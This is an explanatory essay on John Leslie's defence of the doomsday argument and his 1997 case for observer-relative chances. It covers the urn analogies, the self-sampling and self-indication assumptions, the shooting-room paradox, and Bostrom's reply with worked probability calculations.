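# John Leslie on observer-relative chances and the doomsday argument

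## The doomsday argument as Leslie defended it before 1997

The doomsday argument uses a person's birth rank, their position in the order of all human births, to reason probabilistically about how long humanity will last. In the literature, the usual figure for people alive around the year 2000 is about 60 billion. If humanity dies out within a few centuries, that rank is fairly ordinary. If humanity fills the galaxy and lasts for millions of years, everyone alive now belongs to the first tiny fraction of all humans. Defenders conclude that our birth rank should make us expect an earlier end than we would from studying wars, diseases and asteroids alone.

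The astrophysicist Brandon Carter conceived the argument in the early 1980s but did not publish it, according to *A Resource Letter on Physical Eschatology*, a guide to scientific writing on the far future. John Leslie, a philosopher at the University of Guelph in Canada, heard rumours of it from the physicist Frank Tipler and in 1989 became the first to set it out clearly in print, according to *The Doomsday Argument*, a chapter of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Anthropic Bias* (2002). Leslie later wrote more than a dozen papers on the subject and a book, *The End of the World* (1996). According to Leslie, Tipler gave the argument its name. *Too Soon for Doom Gloom?* (Kopf, Krtouš and Page 1994) reports that Carter objected to the name. He had some reason to object, since his own later statement of the argument, in *Anthropic principle in cosmology* (Carter 2004), allows for either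 a catastrophe that cuts our numbers off fairly soon or a gradual decline that starts even sooner and lasts longer.

Leslie's version rests on the view, which he stated in 1990, that without evidence to the contrary one should think of one's position as "fairly typical rather ...". He gave figures in *The end is nigh*, an essay for Times Higher Education in February 1996. Roughly one in ten of all the humans who have ever lived are alive now, so if the race ended soon, we would have lived at an unremarkable time. If it colonised the galaxy, perhaps fewer than one human in ten million would have lived when we did.

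The probabilities here are credences, the degrees of belief that a person's evidence supports. An objective chance belongs to a physical process, such as the decay of an atom, whatever anyone believes. Nobody in this debate thinks that a low birth rank makes a nuclear war physically more likely. Leslie's vocabulary can mislead because he wrote of "chances" where he meant credences, as Bostrom notes in *Observer-Relative Chances in Anthropic Reasoning?*, another chapter of *Anthropic Bias*.

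### Two urns and two human futures

The standard illustration, which Bostrom (1996) uses in *Investigations into the Doomsday Argument*, has two urns. One holds ten balls and the other a million, and in each urn the balls carry consecutive numbers starting from 1. You do not know which urn is which, so your credence that the left one holds ten balls is 1/2. You draw a ball at random from the left urn and it is number 7. An urn of ten yields that ball with probability 1/10, an urn of a million with probability 1/1,000,000. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a credence in the light of evidence, gives:

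P(ten balls | ball 7) = (1/2 × 1/10) / (1/2 × 1/10 + 1/2 × 1/1,000,000) ≈ 0.99999

The ratio between the two probabilities, here 100,000 to 1, determines how much drawing a 7 should change our credence. How small either probability is doesn't matter, which answers the objection people sometimes make that drawing a 7 can't be evidence because any particular number is improbable.

Now put two possible histories of humanity in place of the urns. In one, 200 billion people live in total; in the other, 200 trillion. Your birth rank of 60 billion fits both. If you may treat yourself as a random draw from everyone who ever lives, the probability of having exactly that rank is one in 200 billion on the first history and one in 200 trillion on the second. The ratio is 1,000. Write p for your credence in the smaller total before you consider your rank (your "prior"). Your credence afterwards, in the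 form that Olum (2000) gives in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, is:

p / (p + (1 − p)/1,000)

A prior of 1 per cent becomes about 91 per cent, and a prior of 5 per cent becomes about 98 per cent. But a prior of one in a million rises to only about one in a thousand, so someone who began with it can still reasonably expect a long future.

Leslie was explicit that the argument shifts a prior and does not by itself predict doom. His prior came from a survey of dangers, among them nuclear and biological war, ozone loss, runaway greenhouse warming, accidents in high-energy physics and the replacement of people by computers. In the 1996 essay he put the risk of extinction within five centuries at about 5 per cent on those grounds, then raised it to 40 per cent in light of the doomsday argument. He gave no working, but the change multiplies the odds by about thirteen,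 far less than the thousand in the textbook example. Because the risks depend on what people do, he took the argument as a reason for caution (nuclear disarmament, a watch for incoming asteroids, care with new physics experiments) and not for despair. In *Risking human extinction*, Leslie (1999) still thought that humans might well have a good chance of surviving the next five centuries.

This attention to priors separates Leslie from the astrophysicist Richard Gott, who independently developed a similar argument and published it in *Nature* in 1993. Gott assumed only that we stand at a random point in the sequence of human births. Bostrom calculates that if 60 billion people have been born so far, this assumption gives a 95 per cent probability that between 1.5 billion and 2.3 trillion more will follow. Bostrom objects that the method ignores other evidence. For example, a terrorist about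 to blow up Stonehenge tonight should not use its age to predict how long it will last. Gott later explained that he had assumed a particular vague prior, as Kopf and colleagues report, but that prior still leaves out what we know about bombs and viruses.

An obvious objection to both men is that we never drew our birth rank out of an urn and have known roughly when we live since childhood, so we have no new evidence. Leslie replied with a thought experiment about amnesia, which Bostrom retells. Suppose you have forgotten your birth rank and think the small and large totals equally likely. If you then learned that your rank was 300 billion, you would rule out the small total, so learning that it was below 200 billion must raise your credence in the small total. If learning your rank could lower that credence but never raise it, your beliefs would be incoherent and a bookmaker could exploit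 them. On this view, what matters is whether you had ever taken your rank fully into account, not when you learned it.

The amnesia case is persuasive for people with amnesia, but Bostrom later came to think that it leaves a gap for everyone else. The doomsayer has to describe a situation in which someone knows everything we know about the threats to humanity and yet has no idea of their own birth rank. Bostrom could not find a description that works, and he thought that a sceptic might reasonably keep objecting on this point.

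### Typical of what?

The step from balls to people needs a rule, which Leslie never formulated. Bostrom formulated one, the self-sampling assumption (SSA), under which you should reason as if you were a random sample from all actual observers in your reference class. The reference class is the set of observers from which you treat yourself as a random sample. SSA is a rule for setting credences, not a claim that a lottery placed you in your century. It applies to everyone who will ever exist, including people not yet alive.

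Leslie was flexible about who belongs in the reference class. In *The End of the World* he wrote that "perhaps nothing too much hangs on it", and that you could count descendants with three arms or godlike intelligence as human, or not, depending on whose future you wanted to know about. He compared this to the urn, where you can ask how many balls are red or how many are anything from pink to purple, and get a sound answer to either question. Bostrom thought this was only part of an answer, because some classes must be ruled out. Nobody could have turned out to be an oak tree, so a count of "oaks-or-humans" supports no inference.

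### The emeralds

A more basic objection is that future people do not exist yet. The objector says that I could not have been one of them, so I cannot infer from being here now how many of them there will be. Leslie answered in *The End of the World* with a story that Bostrom (2002) quotes in *Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption*. An experimenter plans to give an emerald to each of three people in one century and, several centuries later, to each of five thousand others. You have an emerald and know the plan, but you don't know which of the two centuries you live in. Leslie asks which one you should bet on.

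The sensible bet is that you live in the later century, because if every recipient bet that way, five thousand would win and three would lose. An objector could reply that if you live in the earlier century, the five thousand are not alive yet, so you had no chance of being among them. That is true, but it doesn't help you decide how to bet, because you don't know which century you live in.

The count of winners and losers proves less on its own than it seems to. Bostrom points out, using a similar case about prisoners guessing the colour of their cells, that a list giving the correct bet for each person by name would beat every other policy. In the emerald case it would win all 5,003 bets. But nobody has a reason to follow such a list, since no recipient can tell the right list from the countless wrong ones. A cruder rule, "be certain that it is the later century", wins as many bets as Leslie's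 advice, but anyone who followed it would have to accept a bet at any odds, and three people would lose heavily. Supporting Leslie's advice therefore takes a further argument about odds. If all the recipients share one credence that it is the later century, then 5,000/5,003, or about 99.94 per cent, is the only value at which a bookmaker could not guarantee himself a profit from the group as a whole, and it is also the value that SSA gives.

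With that repair, the emerald case shows that people who live centuries apart can belong to one reference class. Leslie had a companion case in which the people differ in sex as well as in date. A plan calls for three humans of one sex in one century and five thousand of the other sex many centuries later. You find that you are female, and you conclude that the larger batch was almost certainly the female one. Leslie wrote that it would be a mistake to dismiss this conclusion on the grounds that someone with female genes was bound to find herself female whichever batch was larger. If everyone bets that the larger batch shares their sex, five thousand win and three lose.

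Neither story fully matches the doomsday argument. In both, 5,003 people exist whatever the answer is, and you are only working out where you stand among them. The doomsday argument is about how many people there will be in total. The experimenter also has a firm plan, whereas humanity may have nothing like one. Leslie (1997), in *Observer-relative chances and the doomsday argument*, conceded that his argument is weaker if the present state of the world and its laws do not fix how many people there will be.

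### One coin toss, two answers

In a case from Bostrom's 1996 paper, the total number of people depends on a coin toss. A machine in an otherwise empty universe tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads, or one person if it lands tails. Each person lives in isolation and knows how the machine works. If you are one of these people, how confident should you be that the coin landed heads?

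Under SSA, the probability of heads is 1/2. The coin was fair, and somebody in the reference class would exist either way, so the mere fact that you exist does not favour heads. The rival answer, 10/11, comes from adding what Bostrom calls the self-indication assumption (SIA), which holds that your existence is evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist, in proportion to their number. Ten observers exist on heads and one on tails, so the odds are ten to one in favour of heads.

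If you then learn that you were the first person the machine made, your credence in heads under SSA drops from 1/2 to 1/11, because the one person made on tails is certain to be first, while only one of the ten made on heads is. This is a small-scale version of the doomsday argument. Under SIA, learning this lowers your credence in heads from 10/11 to 1/2, which is why critics of the argument have found SIA attractive.

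Leslie sided with 1/2. In a 1992 paper that Kopf and colleagues quote, he wrote that the other answer treats us "as if we were once immaterial souls harbouring hopes of becoming embodied". In an ordinary lottery the players exist whether or not they get a ticket, so holding one can be a sign that the organisers sold many. But people do not exist before they have bodies. If the coin fell tails, the other nine people are merely possible, so they cannot find themselves anywhere.

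Leslie qualified his answer. Bostrom reports him agreeing that if the machine tossed its coin a great many times, you should be about ten to one confident that you came from a toss that landed heads, because both sorts of group would then actually exist and most people would be in the large ones. Bostrom argued that the number of tosses isn't what matters, since a single toss gives the same result if a thousand other people already exist. If you then learn that you came from the toss, heads is about ten times likelier than tails by SSA alone, because people created by the toss make up about 1 per cent of the population on heads and about 0.1 per cent on tails. The answer of 1/2 holds only where nobody exists independently of the coin.

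Olum challenges the same point. He suggests, in effect, that if we count winners and losers as Leslie did with the emeralds, but include the people who might have existed, the larger group is again favored. He adds that Leslie's treatment produces an odd jump. If tails creates ten billion people and heads creates fewer, your credence in heads stays at 1/2 as the number for heads shrinks to a single person, then falls to zero when heads creates nobody.

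Leslie's premise explains this odd jump, because somebody is there to wonder how the coin fell only if the toss creates at least one person. In *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument*, Bostrom likewise holds that your existence counts against hypotheses on which there would probably be no observers, but gives no further evidence about how many there are.

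## Why Leslie thought indeterminism weakens the argument

In the coin-toss universe, the coin has landed and the number of people is settled by the time anyone wakes up. The total number of humans, however, may depend on wars, inventions and accidents that have not happened yet and that nothing in the present state of the world makes inevitable. In the abstract of his 1997 article, Leslie wrote that if the world is indeterministic, there is no "suitably guaranteed 'fact of the matter'" about how many humans will ever have lived, which weakens the doomsday argument. He added that even then, the argument can caution us against believing that a long future "is as good as determined".

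That last phrase makes sense because an indeterministic world can still contain near-certainties. Nobody can predict when a particular radium atom will decay, yet half of any visible lump of radium will be gone in about 1,600 years. Someone who accepts indeterminism might likewise think humanity's long future is practically guaranteed, perhaps because colonies around many stars would be too scattered for one disaster to reach. Leslie still applied his argument against that belief. If a galactic future were practically guaranteed, we would almost certainly be among the earliest tiny fraction of humans, and our birth rank counts against it just as drawing ball number 7 counts against the urn of a million. He gave up, at least in part, the inference against a future that will be long only if undetermined events go well.

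### What "no fact of the matter" has to mean

If the phrase means only that nobody can know the total, it doesn't affect the doomsday argument, which already assumes this. It also can't just mean that future people do not exist yet, since Leslie had already answered that objection with his emeralds thought experiment.

A much stronger reading is that statements about an undetermined future are neither true nor false until events settle them. There would then be no complete population for you to be a random sample from, so SSA would not apply. This would defeat the argument, not just weaken it, but indeterminism doesn't require this view. If you guess today that a coin will land heads tomorrow, and it does, it is natural to say your guess was true, even if nothing today determined the result.

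The words "suitably guaranteed" fit an intermediate case, in which humanity will turn out to have some total population over time, but the present state of the world and its laws do not fix it. The most plausible reason this would weaken the argument is that if our survival depends on a future event with a known objective chance, it seems we should base our expectations on that chance, following a general rule David Lewis called the Principal Principle. It is hard to see how our birth rank, which is already settled, could give us any further information.

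Franceschi (2009), in *A Third Route to the Doomsday Argument*, takes Leslie's concession to cover cases where the total is not yet settled, and models them with an urn. Someone tosses a fair coin and puts ten numbered balls in the urn however it lands. If it landed heads, he will add another 990 later. You draw a ball before then and get number 5. Your credence in heads should stay at 1/2, because you were drawing from the same ten balls either way. That is right, but it has little to do with indeterminism. The coin has landed before you draw, so the final number of balls is already fixed. Your credence stays at 1/2 because nobody could have drawn the later balls, which would also be true in a fully deterministic world. Franceschi built the model from a good but separate question that William Eckhardt (1997), in *A Shooting-Room View of Doomsday*, put to Leslie: how can a random selection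 give proper weight to people who are not yet born?

### The shooting room

Leslie had a better test case, in which ten people enter a room and someone throws two dice. On a double six, everyone in the room dies and the game ends. On any other throw they leave safely and a hundred new people come in for a fresh throw, then a thousand, and so on. There is no limit to the size of the room or the supply of people. If you are in the room and don't know which batch you belong to, should you expect to get out alive?

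Judging by the dice alone, you should expect to survive, since 35 throws in 36 are harmless. But a double six will eventually come up with probability 1, and whenever it does, the batch in the room will outnumber all earlier batches combined by more than nine to one. So at least 90 per cent of all entrants die. Bartha and Hitchcock (1999), in *The Shooting-Room Paradox and Conditionalizing on Measurably Challenged Sets*, explain that Leslie devised the story as a version of the doomsday argument for a population that grows geometrically, so that a large share of all the people who ever live belong to the last generation.

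Leslie thought you should expect to leave safely if the dice are truly indeterministic, but to die if the throws are deterministic, for instance because somebody reads them off the digits of pi. In *The End of the World*, he wrote of the deterministic case that "disaster is what will come to over 90 per cent" of those who are ever in your situation.

An example that isn't Leslie's shows the appeal of this. Suppose the digits of pi after the decimal point, taken in pairs, replace the dice. The pairs from 00 to 35 stand for the 36 possible throws, with 35 as the double six, and all other pairs are skipped. The digits run 14, 15, 92, 65, 35, so the third throw is fatal and 1,000 of the 1,110 entrants die. That was true before anyone entered. An entrant who has worked this out but doesn't know his batch should plainly expect to die. Leslie's verdict goes further, because it also applies to entrants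 who don't know where in the digits the fatal pair comes.

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen raised a difficulty for the indeterministic half of the verdict by imagining an insurer who covers every entrant. If each entrant's risk of death is 1/36, a premium slightly above 1/36 of the payout should be profitable. But at least 90 per cent of the policies will pay out, so the insurer is certain to be ruined. Leslie replied that the entrant and the insurer can both be right, an idea he defended in 1997 under the name of observer-relative chances.

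### The same game with a limit

The puzzle is easier to understand if the game stops after three batches, whether or not anyone has died. The calculation that follows is the present author's, not Leslie's. There are four possible outcomes:

| How the game ends | Probability | Entrants | Deaths | Share who die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double six on the first throw | 2.78% | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| Double six on the second throw | 2.70% | 110 | 100 | 90.9% |
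| Double six on the third throw | 2.63% | 1,110 | 1,000 | 90.1% |
| No double six | 91.90% | 1,110 | 0 | 0% |

The expected number of entrants is 10 + 100 × 35/36 + 1,000 × (35/36)², or about 1,052, and the expected number of deaths is about 29. Expected deaths are exactly 1/36 of expected entrants, because every batch that enters faces the same chance of a fatal throw. Van Fraassen's insurer therefore breaks even on average if he charges a premium of 1/36 of the payout. In about 92 games out of 100 he collects 1,110 premiums and pays nothing, which balances his losses in the other eight. Reeves and Ivanhoe (2023), in *The Snake Eyes Paradox*, prove for a version with doubling batches that, under any limit, an entrant's chance of dying equals the chance of a fatal throw.

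Suppose the organisers call people at random from 1,110 volunteers, all of whom exist whatever happens. A volunteer who is called should put her risk at 1/36. If her mother then hears that the game ended in a double six, the mother should put the daughter's risk at about 90 per cent. The two figures are compatible because, before the news, both women thought a double six ending only about 3 per cent likely, given that the daughter had been called, and 90 per cent of 3 per cent is about 1/36. The call was evidence of a long and probably harmless game, since most volunteers are never called in a short one.

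If the entrants are the only people who ever exist, SSA gives someone who doesn't know their batch a different chance of dying, about 7.6 per cent, which is nearly three times the dice chance. It averages the share of entrants who die in each outcome, weighted by that outcome's probability. The answers differ because SSA counts each possible history once, however many people are in it, while the ratio of expected deaths to expected entrants gives more weight to histories with more people. SIA also gives those histories more weight, so it brings the answer back to 1/36. SSA and SIA disagree in the same way about the machine and its coin, and their disagreement doesn't depend on whether the dice are deterministic.

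Raising the limit widens the gap between the two answers. The ratio stays at 1/36, but the SSA figure rises to about 46 per cent with 25 batches and 85 per cent with 100, and reaches about 90.3 per cent with no limit. As the limit rises, the harmless outcome becomes less likely, but the number of people in it becomes enormous. With any limit, that outcome remains possible and has enough survivors to keep the overall ratio at 1/36. Without a limit, there is no harmless outcome, and every game that ends kills at least 90 per cent of its players.

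Removing the limit also makes the expected number of entrants infinite. Each batch is ten times as large as the one before and 35/36 as likely to enter, so it adds about 9.7 times as much to the expected total. Expected deaths are infinite for the same reason, so the ratio of expected deaths to expected entrants is undefined.

McCutcheon (2018) shows how much this matters in *Unbounded Expectations and the Shooting Room*. He reverses the dice, so that players lose on everything except a double six, but keeps the roughly tenfold growth (his batches hold 1, 9, 90 and so on). The expected number of players falls to about 1.35, and the puzzle disappears. While she bets, a player puts her chance of winning at 1/36. Afterwards she will either learn that she was the only player, and so must have lost, or put her chance of having won at one in ten. These later credences average 1/36. In his version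 the puzzle arises only when a batch's chance of winning is at least one in ten.

Bartha and Hitchcock argue that both figures could be right even without a limit, if each of infinitely many candidates has the same infinitesimal chance of any given place in the queue. An entrant's risk is then 1/36, and it rises to 90 per cent when she learns that the game is over. But she must also think the game has only about a 3 per cent chance of ever ending, although before she received the call it was certain to end. McCutcheon adds that, on their account, the chance that her batch survives and the next one dies is 1/360, whereas the dice alone make it 35/36 × 1/36, nearly ten times as much. The account is hard to accept because it matches the dice odds for her own batch's throw but not for the next one.

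### Recorded dice

Eckhardt thought the entrant's risk was 1/36 whether or not the dice were deterministic. In his version, players bet that the dice will not show a double six, and a bookmaker who takes every bet is certain to finish ahead, which seems to prove that the bets are bad for the players. Eckhardt answered that the bookmaker is using a doubling scheme, like a roulette player who raises his stake after every loss until he wins. He said such schemes guarantee a profit only to someone with unlimited credit.

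He was right about this. The game has a 78 per cent chance of needing a tenth batch, which is ten billion people, more than are now alive. If the double six comes on the 36th throw, which is the average wait, a bookmaker who takes $100 bets at even money will have paid out about 10^37 dollars by then. If his credit has any limit, he is no longer certain to profit. Van Fraassen's insurer is on the losing side of the same scheme, so the insurer's certain ruin doesn't show that a premium of 1/36 is too low in any game that people could play.

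Eckhardt also objected that if Leslie's split verdict were correct, betting results could serve as a test of determinism, since players should win if the dice are indeterministic and lose if they aren't. That would be absurd, but the objection may fail, because at least 90 per cent of the players lose in every completed game, whichever kind of dice the house uses. Repeating the game wouldn't reveal a difference either, because the longest of a thousand games would typically run to about 260 throws, and its last batch alone would outnumber all the players in the other 999 games. Leslie's position is still awkward, since he has to give opposite advice to two groups of players whose results nobody could tell apart.

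His objection about recorded dice is the one that I would expect most readers to find decisive.

Suppose somebody throws truly indeterministic dice a year early, writes down the results and reads them out as each batch enters. The length of the game is then fixed before the first ten people arrive, so by Leslie's test they should expect to die. If the same dice were thrown during the game, they should expect to survive. Eckhardt held that the game is the same whether the throws are recorded or live. Leslie replied in a footnote that this begs the question.

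The reply is logically fair, because they disagreed about whether the two games are equivalent. But it doesn't explain why an entrant should reverse his expectations on hearing when the dice were thrown, even though every figure in the three-batch table is the same for recorded and live dice.

Bartha and Hitchcock point out that a record would matter if the executioner read it in advance and rigged the queue so that a particular person was certain to be called however short the game was. For that person, being called would no longer be evidence of a long game. If her place among the entrants were otherwise random, her risk would be 7.6 per cent in the three-batch game and about 90 per cent in the unlimited one, the same figures that SSA gives. The record matters here only because it makes the rigging possible. They also object to Leslie's inference from determinism to disaster. Determinism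 implies that some outcome is fixed, but not that the game ends, and the 90 per cent figure depends on its ending.

Eckhardt's position also has a weak point. He wrote that players should not think of themselves as random or typical before they have lost, and put the risk before the throw at 1/36, or about 3 per cent. Yet he seems to allow a player to put it at 90 per cent once the series is over. McCutcheon objects that a player who knows the series will end also knows that she will then put the risk at 90 per cent, so she has no good reason to put it at 3 per cent now. This problem arises only in the unlimited game. With a limit, Eckhardt's 1/36 holds for anyone called from a fixed pool.

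In a mailing-list post, *Doomsday argument & Shooting Room*, the economist Robin Hanson (1996) also accepted 1/36 and called Leslie's appeal to indeterminism "sloppy thinking". He nevertheless thought the doomsday argument might have some force because, unlike us, people who enter the shooting room know the odds. He suggested a variant with two equally likely rules, one in which only a double six is fatal and one in which any double is, where nobody in the room knows which applies. He guessed that being in the room should favour the milder rule, but that seeing how many people were there with you would produce the shift Leslie expected. He left the details for others to work out.

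The figures, which are again the present author's, support him with a qualification. If the organisers call people from a fixed pool and allow ten batches, being called raises your credence in the milder rule from 50 to about 80 per cent. If you then see only nine others in the room, it falls back to 50, because the first batch enters under either rule. But if the entrants are the only people who ever exist, SSA leaves your credence in each rule at 50 per cent when you find yourself in the room, and seeing only nine others raises your credence in the harsher rule to about 86 per cent. This second case has the same structure as the doomsday argument, and the reasoning works equally well with indeterministic dice.

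Eckhardt and Hanson therefore have the stronger case on determinism, though Leslie was right that his argument is weaker in some worlds than in others. It is weakest where people know the chances they face, but nobody knows humanity's chance of surviving the next few centuries. We are more like entrants who can count the people in the room but have not heard the rule. Whether the count should alarm us depends on whether we accept SSA or SIA.

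## The two-groups case of 1997 and Bostrom's answer

Leslie's reply to van Fraassen depends on the claim that an entrant and an insurer can understand the same game equally well and still be right to rate the risk differently. His 1997 article supports this with a case that involves no dice, deaths or future people. Someone randomly divides 100 women into groups of 95 and 5, then tosses a fair coin to decide which is called the Heads group and which the Tails group. Nobody can see how large either group is.

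An outside observer has no reason to think the Heads group is the larger one, so he puts the probability at 50 per cent. Each woman, however, had a 95 per cent chance of entering the larger group. In a passage that Bostrom quotes, Leslie held that she should therefore be 95 per cent confident that "the group I am in" is the larger, although she knows the outsider would give either group only 50 per cent. Leslie wrote in his abstract that she also knows every woman in the other group has equally strong reasons to think that her own group is the larger.

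Leslie called this "somewhat disconcerting", because he thought the difference did not come from one person's ignorance of truths that another knows. He accepted it all the same: "Any air of paradox must not prevent us from accepting these things." One reason to accept it is that if all the women bet that their own group is the larger, 95 win and five lose, much as with the emeralds. To reject the 95 per cent, Leslie would also have had to say that the women should not treat themselves as a random sample of the hundred, and the doomsday argument depends on people reasoning in that way. In a 1999 draft of his reply, Bostrom pointed out that someone less convinced by the doomsday argument could instead take the strange result as a reason to reject SSA.

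### The objection Leslie was answering

Leslie wrote in the abstract that his case allows one to reject "an intriguing new objection" to the doomsday argument, which he called the most interesting it had yet faced. He did not describe the objection there or say who had raised it. It presumably assumed that people who know the same things cannot reasonably hold different credences, since Leslie used his case to deny this.

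PhilArchive, an online archive of philosophy papers, lists four works that the article cites: two by Leslie, Eckhardt's paper on the shooting room, and Tännsjö's (1997) *Doom soon?*, a review of *The End of the World* in an earlier 1997 issue of *Inquiry*. Tännsjö found the doomsday argument unconvincing. Either Eckhardt or Tännsjö could have prompted Leslie's article, but the citations don't show whether either did, and the objection remains unidentified.

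A similar puzzle was circulating at the time. Bostrom described it in the manuscript that contains the coin-tossing machine, and he thanked Leslie for comments on that manuscript. In July 1997, in a mailing-list post also called *The Doomsday argument*, he mentioned that he had recently written a paper on the subject. Nothing shows that this puzzle was the objection Leslie had in mind. Bostrom thought the puzzle rested on a mistake.

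The puzzle adds a bookmaker to the universe in which a coin toss creates ten people on heads or one on tails. If the created people follow Leslie and give heads a probability of 1/2, each should accept a bet on tails at slightly better than even odds. The bookmaker should gladly offer it, since he collects from ten people if the coin landed heads and pays only one if it landed tails. Both sides therefore expect to gain, even though both know how the machine works and neither has seen the coin. They seem to share all the relevant information, so they ought to agree on the odds. The puzzle is supposed to show that the created people should adopt SIA and favour heads.

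Someone defending this argument might say that one extra person makes no real difference, especially if the machine creates ten billion people on heads and one billion on tails. Bostrom agreed that the bookmaker then has almost no effect on the created people's credences, but the bookmaker's own credence changes a great deal. Under SSA, he is about ten times more likely to find himself the bookmaker, rather than one of the others, on tails than on heads. This offsets the ten times as many people from whom he would collect on heads.

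### Where Bostrom found the mistake

Bostrom published his reply to Leslie in the journal *Erkenntnis* in 2000 and adapted it as chapter 8 of *Anthropic Bias*. He supposed that one of the women in the larger group is called Liz, and set out Leslie's reasoning in five steps:

1. Liz is 95 per cent confident that the group Liz is in is the larger.
2. The group Liz is in is the Heads group.
3. So Liz is 95 per cent confident that the Heads group is the larger.
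4. The outsider is only 50 per cent confident that the Heads group is the larger.
5. So chances are observer-relative.

The mistake is in step 3, because Liz doesn't know that she is in the Heads group. Bostrom compared this to Gottlob Frege's discussion of Hesperus and Phosphorus, the evening star and the morning star. Both are the planet Venus, but someone who doesn't know that may be sure that Hesperus shone last night and reasonably doubt that Phosphorus did.

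The arithmetic supports Bostrom's answer. Liz is equally likely to be in the Heads group or the Tails group. If she learned that she was in Heads, she should be 95 per cent confident that Heads is the larger group. If she learned that she was in Tails, she should be only 5 per cent confident of this. The average is 50 per cent, so before she learns which group she is in, she agrees with the outsider about the chance that Heads is the larger. The outsider can also agree with her about her own group. If he picks her name at random from a list of all hundred women, he should be 95 per cent confident that her group is the larger.

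Bostrom also warned that anyone who still insists that the odds for Heads differ between insiders and outsiders could lose money by betting on them. He imagined a philosopher, Mr. L, who takes part in the experiment many times without learning his group's name and always puts the probability that the Heads group is larger at some figure other than 50 per cent. If the figure is 95 per cent, Bostrom would sell him tickets that pay $100 if the Heads group is larger, at $72.50 each, halfway between $50 and $95. Mr. L would buy because he thinks each ticket is worth $95, but only about half would pay out, so he would lose an average of $22.50 per ticket.

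Bostrom hoped that Leslie would not adopt Mr. L's position, and Leslie did not need to. If Mr. L had bet on "my group" at 95 per cent, he would have broken even in the long run. He loses money only because he applies the 95 per cent to "the Heads group", which is the mistake in step 3.

The passages Bostrom quotes don't contain that mistake. Leslie wrote that a woman should give 95 per cent to her group "identified as 'the group I am in'", whether or not she knew its name. That wording separates the two descriptions. But without step 3 it is hard to see what the paradox is. Liz gives 95 per cent to her own group and 50 per cent to the Heads group, although they are the same group. If her 95 per cent conflicts with the outsider's 50 per cent, it also conflicts with her own 50 per cent. Bostrom was right that the paradox disappears, though he may have attributed to Leslie an inference that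 Leslie never made.

### Telling the outsider, and letting the women meet

Bostrom tried to rescue Leslie's conclusion by changing the case so that Liz knows she is in the Heads group. She is then 95 per cent confident that Heads is the larger group. She and the outsider now disagree about the same statement, but only because she knows something he doesn't.

If someone tells him too, his answer should depend on how he came to hear about Liz rather than another woman. If he picked her at random from all hundred, he should move to 95 per cent. If he picked her at random from the larger group and then learned that she was in Heads, he should be certain that Heads is the larger. Liz should also be certain once she knows how he picked her. Bostrom's general point is that a report about someone else reaches you through a selection process, which affects what you can infer from it. Your own observations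 need not reach you that way.

The same point helps with the version in Leslie's abstract, where women in each group are equally convinced that theirs is the larger. Suppose the organisers pick one woman at random from each group and introduce them. If both stayed 95 per cent confident that their own group was larger, each would think the other almost certainly wrong, even after sharing everything they knew.

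They should not stay at 95 per cent, however. A woman in the small group had a 1/5 chance of being the one picked, while a woman in the large group had only a 1/95 chance. By the present author's calculation, the odds that a woman who has been picked belongs to the larger group are:

(95 × 1/95) : (5 × 1/5) = 1 : 1

Both women should therefore lower their confidence to 50 per cent. The same is true if the organisers keep drawing pairs from the whole hundred until they get two women from different groups. Leslie's women can each be 95 per cent confident while they are apart, but the way they meet gives them evidence that removes the conflict.

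### A bookie and a coin

Bostrom then offered his own case, in which he thought credences do differ between observers in an interesting way. Like the earlier puzzle, it adds one person, here called the bookie, to the world of the coin-tossing machine. She exists however the coin lands. Everyone knows the set-up and whether they are the bookie or a member of the group that the toss created.

The bookie is one of eleven people on heads and one of two on tails. SSA therefore gives her this credence in heads:

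P(heads | I am the bookie) = (1/2 × 1/11) / (1/2 × 1/11 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 2/13, or about 15 per cent

For a member of the group, the calculation is:

P(heads | I am in the group) = (1/2 × 10/11) / (1/2 × 10/11 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 20/31, or about 65 per cent

The two credences are almost 50 percentage points apart, although everyone knows that the coin is fair and nobody has seen it. They also depend on how many people exist outside the experiment. With ten such outsiders, the bookie's credence rises to about 36 per cent and the group's to about 85 per cent. With a very large number of outsiders, the figures approach 50 and 91 per cent.

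One would expect people who disagree this much to want to bet against each other. Suppose each member of the group offers to pay the bookie x dollars if the coin landed heads, in return for one dollar from her if it landed tails. A member breaks even on average, by her own credence, when:

20/31 × x = 11/31 × 1, so x = 0.55

The bookie has to allow for the number of people she is betting against. She collects from ten people on heads and pays one on tails, so she breaks even when:

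2/13 × 10x = 11/13 × 1, so x = 0.55

Both sides think 55 cents is the fair price, so at any other price one side should refuse. If everyone had given heads a 50 per cent chance, a member would have paid up to a dollar and the bookie would have accepted anything above ten cents. Both would then have welcomed a bet at 50 cents, as the earlier bookmaker puzzle required.

Bostrom showed that the two fair prices match for any number of group members, bookies and outsiders. He also considered bets between one bookie and one member. If the coin landed heads, somebody has to choose which of the ten members bets, whereas on tails there is only one candidate. A member who learns that she is the one betting should therefore lower her credence in heads from 20/31 to 2/13, the same as the bookie's. The two women make the same correction when they meet.

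### How much the no-betting result proves

Bostrom suggested in the *Erkenntnis* abstract that his finding could give "new indirect support to the doomsday argument". That seems too generous, because SIA passes the same test. Under SIA, the group's credence in heads is 10/11 and the bookie's is 1/2, and both sides calculate a fair price of ten cents. Bostrom had concluded in his earlier manuscript that this kind of test could not settle whether to accept SIA. The result answers one objection to SSA but gives no reason to prefer it to SIA, its main rival.

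Agreement on 55 cents also doesn't show that the price is sensible. Going by the coin's objective chance alone, the bookie is equally likely to collect $5.50 or pay $1, so she gains $2.25 on average. Under SSA she doesn't expect that gain, because finding herself the bookie has made her think tails much more likely. If many such games took place in the same world, people in the other games would count as outsiders, and the SSA price would fall towards ten cents. SSA supports a price so far from the one the coin's chance suggests only when the game is isolated, with no long run of other games to check the price against.

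Bostrom's proof also requires everyone to apply SSA with the same reference class, a choice Leslie had left flexible in the doomsday argument. Suppose the group's members leave the bookie out of their reference class, while she counts everybody. They will give heads a 50 per cent chance and pay up to a dollar, but she will still accept anything above 55 cents. At 75 cents, both sides would expect a profit.

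### What is left of observer-relativity

The bookie's evidence differs from the group's only in indexical information, which is information about who, where or when you are. The bookie knows "I am the bookie", and a member of the group knows "I am in the group". Bostrom concluded that people who share all their other evidence can be rationally required to disagree about something that isn't indexical, such as how a coin landed. He did not find this troubling, since indexical statements can have non-indexical implications, as "I have blue eyes" implies that somebody has blue eyes.

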